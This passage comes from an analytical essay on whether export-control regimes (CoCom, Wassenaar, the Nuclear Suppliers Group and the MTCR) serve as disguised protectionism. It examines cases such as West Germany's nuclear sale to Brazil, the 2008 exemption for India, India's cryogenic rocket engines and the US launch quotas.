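The history of removals is some evidence that they did not. According to an estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the CoCom embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, then settled at around 150 in the 1970s. The estimate is rough because the lists were secret and one entry could cover many products. To prepare for a list review, American officials compared what CoCom, neutral and communist countries could already make. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan pressed to remove widely available items, and in the mid-1980s, after a ten-year argument, CoCom dropped lower-level computers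 from the list.

Wassenaar members still remove items from the control lists. In December 2025 they dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, which they judged to be no longer militarily significant (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025).

But suppliers who cared only about profit would also stop controlling items that buyers could get elsewhere. Removals would also be expected under the French account of CoCom, in which members dropped their objections once they had caught up. Removals are evidence against the charge of protectionism mainly when an item was still hard to obtain and members released it because its military importance had faded. The 2025 removals may fit this description, but the chair's statement does not mention whether the items were available from other countries.

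The behaviour of exporters is better evidence. American exporters campaigned for looser controls, when they should have defended the lists if the lists had been protecting the firms that made the listed goods. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, which argues the exporters' case, cites a National Academies estimate that the system cost them $9.3 billion a year. Computer companies complained that the US government interpreted CoCom's rules more strictly than the allies did, according to a 1985 report, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*. Congress's auditors at GAO found that the United States was also slower than other major members to implement list changes.

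The lobbying does not rule out protectionist motives. Firms that sold machine tools would complain about losing Soviet customers, but a firm that feared competition from Soviet factories might quietly welcome the controls. Exporters also had a commercial reason to want any controls to be joint. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* reports that Congress wanted coordination partly so that American exporters would not lose sales to foreign competitors with more freedom to sell. That motive concerns rival suppliers. It explains why a government that has decided to refuse a buyer wants other governments to refuse too, but it doesn't show that the government refused in order to hold the buyer back.

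### Controls outside the regime, 2022–2026

Wassenaar's consensus rule has allowed Russia to veto several proposed additions to the lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. According to an analysis quoted in WorldECR (2024), a trade-control journal, Russia stays in to keep its international status, to ensure that the arrangement is not directed against it, and to block proposals that could harm its economic or security interests.

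The deadlock is partial, since members still agree on smaller changes, such as the revised entries on lasers and imaging sensors adopted in 2025. When a veto blocks other changes, a growing number of states adopt controls of their own. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden have all adopted national controls on emerging technologies. EU law lets member states apply one another's national lists, and in July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of them to make this easier, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

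The EU as a whole followed in 2025. In May, its member states told the European Commission (2025) that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission relied on these commitments to add quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems and chipmaking equipment to the EU list in November. Wassenaar's members had failed to agree on these controls, and Covington's *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026) points out that the regime's own lists did not include them.

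It did so again in 2026. New entries that took effect on 20 November include equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, and for cleaning single wafers, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). The same month, Britain's government laid similar regulations before Parliament, due to take effect on 1 December. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) attributes the British controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing to "wider international commitments", separately from the changes the regimes had agreed.

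Moving the controls into smaller groups makes the charge of disguised protectionism more plausible. A joint refusal to sell is easier to maintain when fewer suppliers have to take part, and the states now acting together include major makers of chip equipment. They do not need the consent of India, Mexico or South Africa, which are more likely than the Netherlands or Britain to see the controls as buyers do. Russia's veto was self-interested, but it gave one likely target of the controls a say in them. According to Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry body, the Commission has also given a commercial argument for uniform EU controls, saying they create a level playing field for businesses. Uniform controls would even out the burden among European exporters, but they would also stop one exporter from supplying a buyer that the others had refused.

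Two facts weigh against the charge. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that states had proposed and discussed the items within Wassenaar before adopting the controls themselves, and it attributes the failure to agree to Russia's veto. If no one else objected, members with little chip industry to protect were willing to accept the same controls. Russia was also at war, which gave the others an obvious reason to restrict military technology and Russia an obvious reason to stop them.

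The new controls, however, lack a restraint that Wassenaar had. Its members promised not to direct the arrangement against any state, and a purchaser's government could at least cite that promise in an argument. Supporters of tighter chip controls now name their target openly. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) urges the United States to rally its partners to keep China from equipment critical to its military ambitions.

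## The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974–2026

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the supplier regime for nuclear technology, must consult the government that refused a sale before making that sale themselves, while members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can go ahead without asking. This makes the NSG more plausibly a cartel than Wassenaar, and many developing countries have called it one. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) counts 48 member governments, up from seven at the start, which makes the NSG the largest of the regimes.

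### India's test and the first guidelines

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a programme that foreign suppliers had helped to build for civilian purposes. Plutonium forms in a reactor's fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate it from the spent fuel. Enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, is another way to make material for a bomb. Both processes can also make fuel for power stations, so a buyer can always give a civilian reason for wanting them.

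In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) uses archives in several countries to show that India obtained its nuclear technology on easy terms because the sellers were competing. In 1951 France agreed to help India develop a research reactor in a five-year project under French authority. Indian officials made sure that other Western suppliers heard about the agreement, and in 1955 Britain gave India a better reactor design and more control. India produced the plutonium for its 1974 test with a reactor from Canada and reprocessing technology from the United States. It refused international inspection of its imports and made separate arrangements with each seller.

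The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 did not close this route, because by 1974 neither India nor France, one of the main sellers, had joined. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in civilian use. Under Article III, no member may supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, unless safeguards apply. From 1971 to 1974 some of the suppliers, meeting as the Zangger Committee, worked out which exports this covered. They called the result a trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

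The United States and the Soviet Union responded to the test by bringing the main suppliers together. Maletta and colleagues date the group to 1974, while Gheorghe dates it to 1975. France and West Germany joined only under pressure from both superpowers. The members adopted guidelines in January 1976. Pretorius (2013), in *Nuclear Politics of Denial*, considers the original text not very specific or restrictive. It called on suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. A buyer of enrichment technology had to agree not to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent without the supplier's consent.

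### What the rules require

The members tightened the rules in 1992, after the Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme that had drawn on foreign suppliers. They added a second control list for dual-use items that could contribute significantly to making a bomb. They also agreed that a state without nuclear weapons must accept full-scope safeguards before it can buy anything on the trigger list. These safeguards cover all of a country's nuclear activities, including those it developed itself, whereas older agreements might cover only the imported reactor.

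Denial notices and the no-undercut rule date from the same year. A government that refuses a licence notifies the other members, who agree not to approve an essentially identical sale to that buyer for three years without first consulting the government that refused. Pretorius explains that a member can still approve the sale after consulting, provided it tells the others.

The group changes its guidelines and lists only by consensus, but the seller's government makes the final decision on each licence. Members have no veto like the one they held in CoCom. Gheorghe's theoretical model of a nuclear cartel, in which a single objection stops a sale, describes a stronger arrangement than the one the suppliers wrote down.

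According to Pretorius, the no-undercut rule also has a commercial motive that suppliers seldom acknowledge: it spreads the cost of lost orders among all of them. As in CoCom, this motive concerns rival suppliers rather than the buyer.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil, 1975–1977

The first commercial dispute began before the group had guidelines. On 27 June 1975 West Germany signed an agreement with Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, to supply up to eight power reactors over 15 years, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and staff training. At about 12 billion marks, it was the largest single export order in German history, according to *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021). *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014) notes that no developing country had previously bought a full nuclear fuel cycle.

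Westinghouse had an obvious interest in the matter. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, an archival study of American policy towards Brazil, notes that the company held the contract to build and fuel Angra I, Brazil's first power reactor. Gall (1976) reports that the German seller, Kraftwerk Union, used a reactor design that its senior partner, Siemens, had developed under a Westinghouse licence, and that Westinghouse suspended the licence in 1970 once the new firm began competing with it abroad.

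The Ford administration tried to slow West Germany's nuclear sale to Brazil. Fred Iklé, who ran the US arms control agency, suggested that Bonn wait until the suppliers had agreed on guidelines. Peter Hermes, Germany's chief negotiator, objected that if Germany waited, it would lose the order without helping to prevent proliferation, and the Americans might take the order themselves. Foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher repeated this suspicion about the Americans to his Brazilian counterpart when they met to sign the agreement. US Senator John Pastore said the sale would make a mockery of the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of Latin America.

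Jimmy Carter had called for a worldwide moratorium on exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the dispute grew much worse after his election in November 1976. In talks the following February, the State Department's Joseph Nye argued that the NPT was no longer enough, given how India had built its bomb. The Germans replied that the treaty guaranteed access to peaceful technology and that Brazil had accepted IAEA safeguards on the plants Germany was supplying. American officials answered that Brazil could use what it learned from those plants to build military ones.

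German industry speculated about "concealed interests" behind Carter's policy. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt credited Carter with idealism, but told the Italian prime minister that much of American industry, politics and organised labour also had "tangible motives of competition".

The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* describes widespread Brazilian mistrust, encouraged by press coverage, of American efforts to block or change the agreement and keep Brazil dependent. The Brazilian government also cited doubts about American supplies of enriched uranium. A country that makes its own fuel has less to fear from its supplier, so the Brazilian complaint was more about who would control the fuel afterwards than about a lost reactor order.

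### Was Washington defending Westinghouse?

Brazil had approached Westinghouse first, and turned to the Germans only because the US government would not let the company sell a full fuel cycle. This is evidence against the theory that the US objected to the German deal to protect Westinghouse, because a government that wanted the order for Westinghouse could have allowed the sale. Hilfrich, who worked mainly in German archives, suggests that Germany's commercial interest influenced its view of American motives.

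The private papers are more persuasive than anything American officials said in public. When Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote to him that Brazil clearly wanted to keep open the option of nuclear arms, Carter replied that this was clear to him too. Some officials in the German foreign ministry objected to the sale for the same reasons as the Americans.

Governments with no stake in Westinghouse also applied pressure. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, lists the Soviet Union, Britain and the Netherlands. The Brazilian Embassy in Bonn relayed a report in the magazine Der Spiegel that Moscow was now pressing Bonn to revise the agreement (*Cable no. 319*, March 1977).

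The United States treated another customer in much the same way, at some risk to its own exporters. Gheorghe writes that it persuaded France in 1975 and 1976 to withdraw the offer of a reprocessing plant to South Korea. It also threatened to end all nuclear trade and to withhold funding for reactors it had already sold to Seoul. But American officials also used political pressure to win orders. A few years earlier, they had helped an American company beat a British one to a South Korean reactor contract, with the aid of official loans.

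The German suspicion makes more sense if it concerns the terms of competition rather than the order itself. Kraftwerk Union could offer the fuel cycle and Westinghouse could not, which helped the Germans sell reactors. If every supplier had adopted the American ban, Westinghouse would no longer have been at that disadvantage. The ban was even-handed, since Washington had imposed it on its own company first, but extending it to everyone else would still have been good for American business.

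In a better example of a refusal that steered the buyer towards the supplier's own service, Britain and the Netherlands vetoed the export of gas centrifuge technology to Brazil. Brazil and West Germany had wanted to use centrifuges for enrichment, but the technology belonged to Urenco, a consortium of West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. Brazil had to settle for the jet nozzle, an experimental German process, and Urenco was to supply Brazil with enriched uranium until the new plant worked. Urenco therefore stood to sell Brazil fuel after refusing it the means of making its own. Bandarra reports the veto and the supply arrangement but doesn't suggest that the partners planned this outcome. Centrifuges were also a real proliferation danger, as Pakistan later showed.

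The German motives are easier to document than the American ones. Bandarra identifies three: to strengthen the governing coalition, to win a larger share of the world nuclear market, and to make the jet nozzle viable. Hermes said domestic demand accounted for only 40 percent of the German nuclear industry's business. In March 1977 Schmidt showed the American secretary of state figures on the German jobs at risk.

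Bonn kept the contract but agreed not to make similar sales in future. The reactors ran far behind schedule. Angra I, the plant Westinghouse was building, also ran far behind, so any attempt to help Westinghouse in Brazil failed. The Wilson Center attributes much of Brazil's difficulty to foreign restrictions.

### Two meanings of "cartel"

Scholars and critics both call the NSG a cartel, but they mean different things. In a safeguards cartel, suppliers agree not to win orders by offering laxer conditions. In a market cartel, they agree to limit competition so they can keep their customers and prevent buyers from becoming sellers. Both limit what a buyer can get, so both meet the definition of a cartel used so far.

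Gheorghe describes a safeguards cartel, in which great powers organise nuclear suppliers so that buyers cannot play one off against another for a lower price, a more capable plant or weaker inspections. Great powers can do this only if they are not too busy competing with each other. Seven of the ten states that have ever had nuclear weapons acquired them between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were at their most hostile. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014 the number of nuclear-armed states did not change, because North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave its weapons up.

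Suppliers competed for Romania's business in the 1970s, when it wanted "hot cells", shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel. Romania negotiated with an American company while sounding out suppliers in four other countries. In 1978 it bought from a French firm that offered a much better price and less intrusive inspections. The NSG existed by then, but its rules were still too loose to prevent the sale, and in 1985 Romanian scientists extracted a small amount of plutonium.

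*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) is often read alongside Gheorghe's work, but it describes a cartel of two superpowers that protects their own military advantage, not anyone's sales. In its game-theoretic model, the superpowers collude to force some states to comply with the NPT. Coercion takes so many resources that this works only if most states comply voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017) explain that joint enforcement divides the burden and stops either superpower from exploiting the other's restraint. One of them, the historian Leopoldo Nuti, thinks the model neglects the wider Cold War, especially Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

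The two kinds of cartel should behave differently:

| Question | Safeguards cartel | Market cartel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do members stop selling? | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and anything without safeguards | Whatever would help a buyer become a competitor | Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975 |
| Do members compete for reactor orders? | Yes, under similar safeguards | Little, or they divide the customers | Several have competed, recently in Saudi Arabia |
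| Whom do members refuse? | Buyers that reject full safeguards | Likely competitors, even with full safeguards | The group publishes no figures |

Reactor sales are the most useful test of whether the group acts as a market cartel, because the orders are large and a cartel would have good reason to share them out. The guidelines do not allocate orders. Under them, suppliers should encourage use of the international commercial market where proliferation is not a concern. When Saudi Arabia announced plans for nuclear power, China, Russia and the United States all put in bids, and France and South Korea were also possible suppliers. *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, an article of 1976, argued that a cartel could reduce economic uncertainty for the industry as well as control sensitive exports, but the suppliers adopted only the export controls.

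The fall in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fits either kind of cartel. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, doubts that a cartel is needed to explain it. Treaties and norms against proliferation grew stronger over the same decades, and suppliers may have learned from India what was unsafe to sell. The group also did not always hold together. West Germany signed its contract with Brazil and refused to cancel it, although Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, counts Brazil among the latecomers that faced coordinated supplier discipline.

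The charge that the group acts as a market cartel is most plausible for enrichment. A state that already has an enrichment plant can sell fuel to states that do not, and a ban on exporting plants keeps those customers buying. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed almost exactly such a ban, under which suppliers would refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. In return, those states would have reliable access to fuel at reasonable cost. An international fuel bank could ease the buyers' dependence, but it would not give them an industry of their own.

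Most members rejected the Bush proposal. In 2008, after four years of deadlock, the United States agreed to a list of criteria instead, and the members adopted one in 2011. Among other things, a buyer of these plants must belong to the NPT and fully comply with it. The members' refusal to adopt a permanent ban is good evidence that the group as a whole was not running a market cartel, but it does not prove that they were disinterested. Some may have hoped to build or sell such plants themselves, and Pretorius thinks each supplier considered its own industry as well as the danger.

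On the whole, the evidence fits a safeguards cartel better. Gheorghe's theory predicts that suppliers would again compete by relaxing their terms if the cartel's members stopped cooperating. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns that great-power rivalry is already eroding the cooperation that non-proliferation has depended on.

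### The right to peaceful technology

Buyers have a legal argument against the NSG that they lack against Wassenaar. Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing states, regards this as part of what the nuclear powers agreed to in return for other countries giving up the bomb. Its members argue that a self-selected group of suppliers has no right to add conditions to a treaty, and they want all countries to negotiate any further restrictions.

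The suppliers reply that the right has limits. The United States maintains that a supplier may first judge whether a sale is consistent with the treaty's purpose of preventing proliferation. France has argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, while conceding that the rules on those might be too strict. The suppliers also argue that agreed conditions make trade easier, because a seller that trusts the safeguards will sell more readily. They can point out that at the 1990 review conference the NPT's members themselves recommended full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply.

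The suppliers have the stronger argument over individual sales, because the NPT's duty to facilitate exchange does not oblige a country to sell a particular plant to a particular buyer. Their argument is weaker when they demand more of buyers than the treaty does. The main example is the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to undeclared sites. Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed why inspectors needed it, but the NPT does not require it.

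South Africa made this objection from inside the NSG. It had accepted an additional protocol in 2002, so it had nothing to lose from the condition, but it opposed making the protocol compulsory for buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Pretorius attributes this partly to South Africa's membership of the Non-Aligned Movement and its unwillingness to help deny others a treaty right, and partly to its own security and commercial interests. Brazil and Argentina, which had no protocol, objected too. The 2011 guidelines accept a regional system of nuclear accounting as an alternative, which matches the arrangement Brazil and Argentina already had. Because the group works by consensus, members could obtain wording that suited them, a power that buyers outside the group lacked.

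In a 2022 document, the group stated that "few NPT parties" had ever failed to get items on its lists, and that almost all refusals concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. If true, this would largely answer the Non-Aligned states' objections, and it is the pattern a safeguards cartel would produce. But Maletta and colleagues note that the group neither collects nor publishes data on licences, so nobody outside it can check the claim. Publishing the denials would be an obvious remedy.

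The closest available figures come from the European Union, whose member states issued 813 denials for dual-use exports in 2022. The denied exports were worth 0.04 percent of the value of the EU's goods exports. These figures cover all dual-use items without separating out nuclear ones, and they omit sales for which exporters never applied because they expected a refusal.

Nuclear programmes fail mainly for reasons other than refusals. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of countries that tried to adopt nuclear power, which mostly attribute failure to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as nuclear accidents.

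### The exemption for India, 2008

In September 2008, the group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. This decision is the clearest test of whether the group treats like cases alike. India had not joined the NPT and was still making nuclear weapons. The United States had campaigned for the exemption, and the other members agreed by consensus, some reluctantly. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

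India was an attractive market for nuclear suppliers because it was short of uranium and planned to build many reactors. That same month, its government promised to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of generating capacity from American companies. The United States and India signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in October, and France and Russia signed their own with India before the end of the year. Maletta and colleagues observe that such American agreements also serve US foreign and economic policy. In this case, the foreign policy aim was to strengthen India as a counterweight to China.

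Pakistan has long complained that India receives special treatment. The two countries were alike on the points the rule covered, since both had stayed outside the NPT, tested nuclear weapons and kept part of their programmes closed to inspectors. The suppliers had a serious reason to distinguish between them, because Pakistani centrifuge technology had reached Iran and North Korea. Gheorghe reports that experts doubt Pakistan's claim that rogue individuals were responsible. But India was also a much bigger customer, and it received the exemption even though its own nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

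Security and commerce both favoured India, so the outcome cannot show which mattered more. India's promises are better evidence, because inspections and a halt to testing reduce the danger of a sale, while a promise to buy American reactors is only a commercial concession.

The exemption for India was not protectionism, because the suppliers relaxed a rule to sell more. A market cartel might also have wanted the Indian orders, but it would not have needed a safeguards rule that kept its members out of a large market for 16 years. The exemption still damages the group's case, because the members waived a safety condition for a valuable customer. A less valuable customer could reasonably ask whether it had been refused on safety grounds or because it had less to spend.

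The expected American sales did not follow, and more than 15 years later no American company had begun building a reactor in India, partly because Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Pakistan continued to buy reactors from China, an NSG member since 2004. China maintained that an earlier contract covered the sales, while Gheorghe regards them as undermining a key rule of the group. Neither India nor Pakistan has become a member. The United States and Russia have supported India's admission, China has favoured Pakistan's, and any member can block either.

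### The vote moves to the United Nations

China has since taken the buyers' complaint to the UN General Assembly. It has sponsored three resolutions on "peaceful uses", which express concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and criticise the export control regimes, including the NSG:

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
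| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

Support grew by 27 votes while the opposition stayed the same size. Abstentions fell by eight, so most of the net gain came from higher turnout. China worked for these votes. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, China and 53 African countries committed to supporting the next resolution.

Several governments and commentators believe that China's real target is the American-led restrictions on semiconductors and quantum computers, and that nuclear technology gives it a respectable legal argument against them. The wording of the 2024 resolution lends this some support, since it describes the restrictions as increasing and condemns "unilateral coercive measures". The resolution demands less of the regimes themselves than the 2022 text, which called for them to be open to all states. It asks only that they be transparent and inclusive, in line with their mandates.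 Maletta and colleagues argue that much of the criticism should be directed at individual governments, since the NSG neither decides on licences nor imposes restrictions on particular countries.

The votes are better evidence of resentment, and sometimes of Chinese diplomacy, than of refusals. The suppliers were also split. Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, all NSG members, voted for all three resolutions. Argentina abstained in 2022 and voted against in 2024, while Brazil, which had just chaired the group, voted in favour.

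## The Missile Technology Control Regime and the launch market, 1987–2026

In 1987 the G7 industrial democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to restrict exports of rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear weapons. The regime expanded in 1992 to cover systems for delivering chemical and biological weapons as well, and it now has 35 members, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). Rockets also launch satellites for paying customers, so refusing an export to prevent a missile program can keep a competitor out of the launch business.

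### What members may export

The MTCR divides its control list into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres, the factories that make them, and major components such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems. Governments apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, which means they rarely approve an export. The regime's only absolute ban is on exporting complete production facilities, as the former American non-proliferation official Van Diepen explains in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*.

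Category II covers other rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 kilometres, along with many materials and parts, most of which have uses outside missiles. Governments can approve these exports more freely. The MTCR (2017) notes that each government decides its own licences, as in the other supplier regimes.

The MTCR places space launchers in Category I alongside missiles and regards the two technologies as virtually identical. Launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, several stages and accurate guidance.

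Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs", provided that those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. This condition removes most of the assurance, because a launcher that shares its technology with a missile could nearly always contribute to one. SIPRI's *NewSpace and the Commercialization of the Space Industry* (2022) confirms that the rules contain no general exception for space programmes, only limited technical ones for particular items. A supplier can therefore cite the guidelines against almost any new launcher, whether it fears a missile or a commercial rival.

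### India's cryogenic engines, 1991–1994

Many communications satellites operate in geostationary orbit, high above the equator, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) planned to put heavy satellites there using a rocket with a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen stored at very low temperatures. These propellants yield more energy for their weight than the solid fuel India was using, but only a few space powers could build the engines.

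ISRO received three offers for an engine. Arianespace, the European launch company, wanted 8 billion rupees, according to an old press report on the website Sikh Heritage Education. The American firm General Dynamics asked a price that the space historian Brian Harvey, quoted in Sanskriti Magazine, describes as prohibitive. Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency, asked for 2.35 billion rupees and offered the know-how as well.

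ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos in January 1991. According to The Week, ISRO ordered two cryogenic stages, with an option on three more and the technology to make them in India. Estimates of the contract's value range from $120 million to $350 million. The chairman of India's space commission told PTI, the Indian news agency, that ISRO would build every engine from the third onward.

The United States had recently made sanctions mandatory for trade that broke the regime's guidelines. S. Chandrashekhar, an ISRO official, warned his colleagues that the deal broke them and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. He later said that nobody had listened.

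Russia inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up. President Yeltsin suspended the transfer on 18 April 1992 under threat of sanctions, and ten days later Russia promised to resume it, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*. On 11 May the United States imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to, imports from and government contracts with Glavkosmos and ISRO. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) reports that all the regime's members had judged the sale inconsistent with the guidelines, and that Washington might waive the sanctions if the parties ended the deal. In Scherr's *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions* (1992), the department's spokesman argued that nobody could separate peaceful from military purposes, so the rule had to depend on the technology itself.

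In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened Russia with more sanctions over its sale of rocket technology to India, but also offered the prospect of "billions" in contracts, including launches of American commercial satellites. On 15 July Russia agreed to freeze the sale and renegotiate it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). It could still ship some engines, but not the know-how or equipment for making them. In return, the United States reopened talks on commercial cooperation in space, which it had halted because of the sale. On 16 July a Russian official told India's ambassador that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology. He cited force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from a contract it cannot perform because of events beyond its control.

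India settled for seven finished engines without the technology, four at first and three later, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported in The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The price then rose from about $100 million to $202 million because the Russians demanded dollars instead of rupees, according to Flight International. That was about $29 million per engine, although an American official had guessed in 1993 that the engines might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each without the technology. Russia therefore gained something by refusing to transfer the technology. ISRO had intended to build the third engine itself, but now had to buy that one and the next four from Russia.

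### Launch quotas for China, Russia and Ukraine

Russia also wanted to launch satellites for foreign customers, and Washington could prevent it. Almost every Western satellite was American or contained American parts, so its owner needed a US export licence to send it to a foreign launch site. The government had security reasons to withhold the licence, since engineers at the site might learn from the satellite. But withholding it also kept Western customers from using the foreign rocket.

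China was the first country to negotiate access to the launch market. In 1988 the satellite maker Hughes applied for licences to have three satellites launched there. The rocket makers General Dynamics and Martin Marietta objected that China would become a cheap competitor (van Fenema, 1999, *The international trade in launch services*). The Reagan administration approved the licences on condition that China sign three agreements, one protecting the satellite technology, one covering liability for accidents, and one restricting China's launch sales. The State Department told Congress that "allowing limited competition now" would strengthen the American launch industry before other countries entered the market.

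The Russian agreement came on 2 September 1993, seven weeks after the engine settlement. On the same day, Russia signed a memorandum promising to follow the missile regime's rules. *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed* (Pitts, 1993) quotes a senior American official who put the memorandum "at the top of the list" in importance. Van Fenema describes the agreement and the memorandum as parts of one package, which also included a merger of the two countries' space station plans and at least $400 million in space cooperation. That sum matched what Russia expected to lose by breaking its contract with India.

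The main terms of the launch agreements were:

| Agreement | Launches allowed to geostationary orbit | Price rule |
|---|---|---|
| China, January 1989 | 9 in six years | Prices on a par with those of Western companies |
| Russia, September 1993 | 8 by the end of 2000, plus one already approved; at most 2 a year | Special talks if a bid was more than 7.5% below the lowest from a market economy |
| China, March 1995 | 11 by the end of 2001 | Bids less than 15% below Western ones presumed fair |
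| Ukraine, December 1995 | 5 by the end of 2001, plus 11 for joint ventures under American control | A similar 15% threshold |

A seller could bid below these percentages if it could justify the lower price by differences such as higher insurance costs. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Guidelines for U.S. Implementation of the Agreement* (1994) required Russia to provide that justification. Trade officials would also keep the State and Commerce departments informed about the agreement so that those departments could consider it when deciding on export licences.

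Inmarsat, an international satellite organisation, agreed to pay $61.6 million to launch one satellite on Europe's Ariane rocket and $36 million to launch another on Russia's Proton. Insurance and modifications brought the Proton total to about $46 million. This was the Proton launch that Washington had already approved. If a later customer had received the same Ariane bid, any Russian offer below about $57 million would have led to talks.

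The United States relaxed the limits as its own companies acquired stakes in the foreign rockets. Lockheed formed a joint venture to sell Protons and criticised the Russian quota as artificial. Most of Ukraine's allowance went to joint ventures such as Sea Launch, in which Boeing held 40 percent. To qualify, a venture needed a controlling American partner and a significant share of American goods and services. In January 1996 the United States raised Russia's total from nine launches to as many as 20. McDonnell Douglas protested; by then it was the only American maker of large rockets without a Russian or Ukrainian partner.

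### Security licences on market terms

The quotas are good evidence that Washington traded security licences for commercial concessions, as it later did when it attached payments to licences for AI chips. Separate agreements already protected the satellites' technology at the launch sites. With those safeguards in place, the risk of a launch leaking secrets was the same whether it was China's ninth or tenth, or whether a Proton sold for $40 million or $57 million, so the limits on numbers and prices mattered mainly to rival launch companies. The Defense Department had testified that entering the launch business would add nothing to China's military capabilities.

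The American government could still defend the quotas as ordinary trade policy. Neither China nor Russia had a market economy, so their prices might not have reflected their costs. The *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993) openly states that it aims to avoid disrupting the launch market, so the protection was hardly disguised. Russia had also been almost completely shut out before, and nine launches gave it more access than one. *U.S. National Space Policy and Bilateral Launch Service Agreements* (Burnett and Lihani, 1996) notes that the American government envisaged letting the agreements expire, and the Clinton administration did end the Russian and Ukrainian quotas.

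The United States also came to use the quotas for security purposes. In January 1999 it said it would not raise Russia's limit, which had been set for commercial reasons, until Russian enterprises stopped helping Iran's missile programme.

None of this proves that Washington blocked India's access to engine technology to protect American launch companies. In its settlement with Russia, the United States opened the launch market to Russia, against the wishes of some American rocket makers, in return for a promise about missiles. Russia and the Soviet Union had carried out almost 2,700 launches by 1996, while India's new rocket had not yet flown. A government that cared mainly about protecting its launch industry would not have admitted such an experienced competitor to keep out a beginner. However, Washington had offered in June 1992 to negotiate Russia's entry, so Russia might have obtained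 some access without giving up the Indian contract.

Indian critics saw a commercial motive, and ISRO did hope to enter the launch market by 2000. A single foreign order to build and launch a satellite would bring in $100 million, an ISRO scientist said in India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance*. An American and a European company had also lost out on the engine order, and their governments belonged to the regime that condemned the sale. But neither company got the order afterwards.

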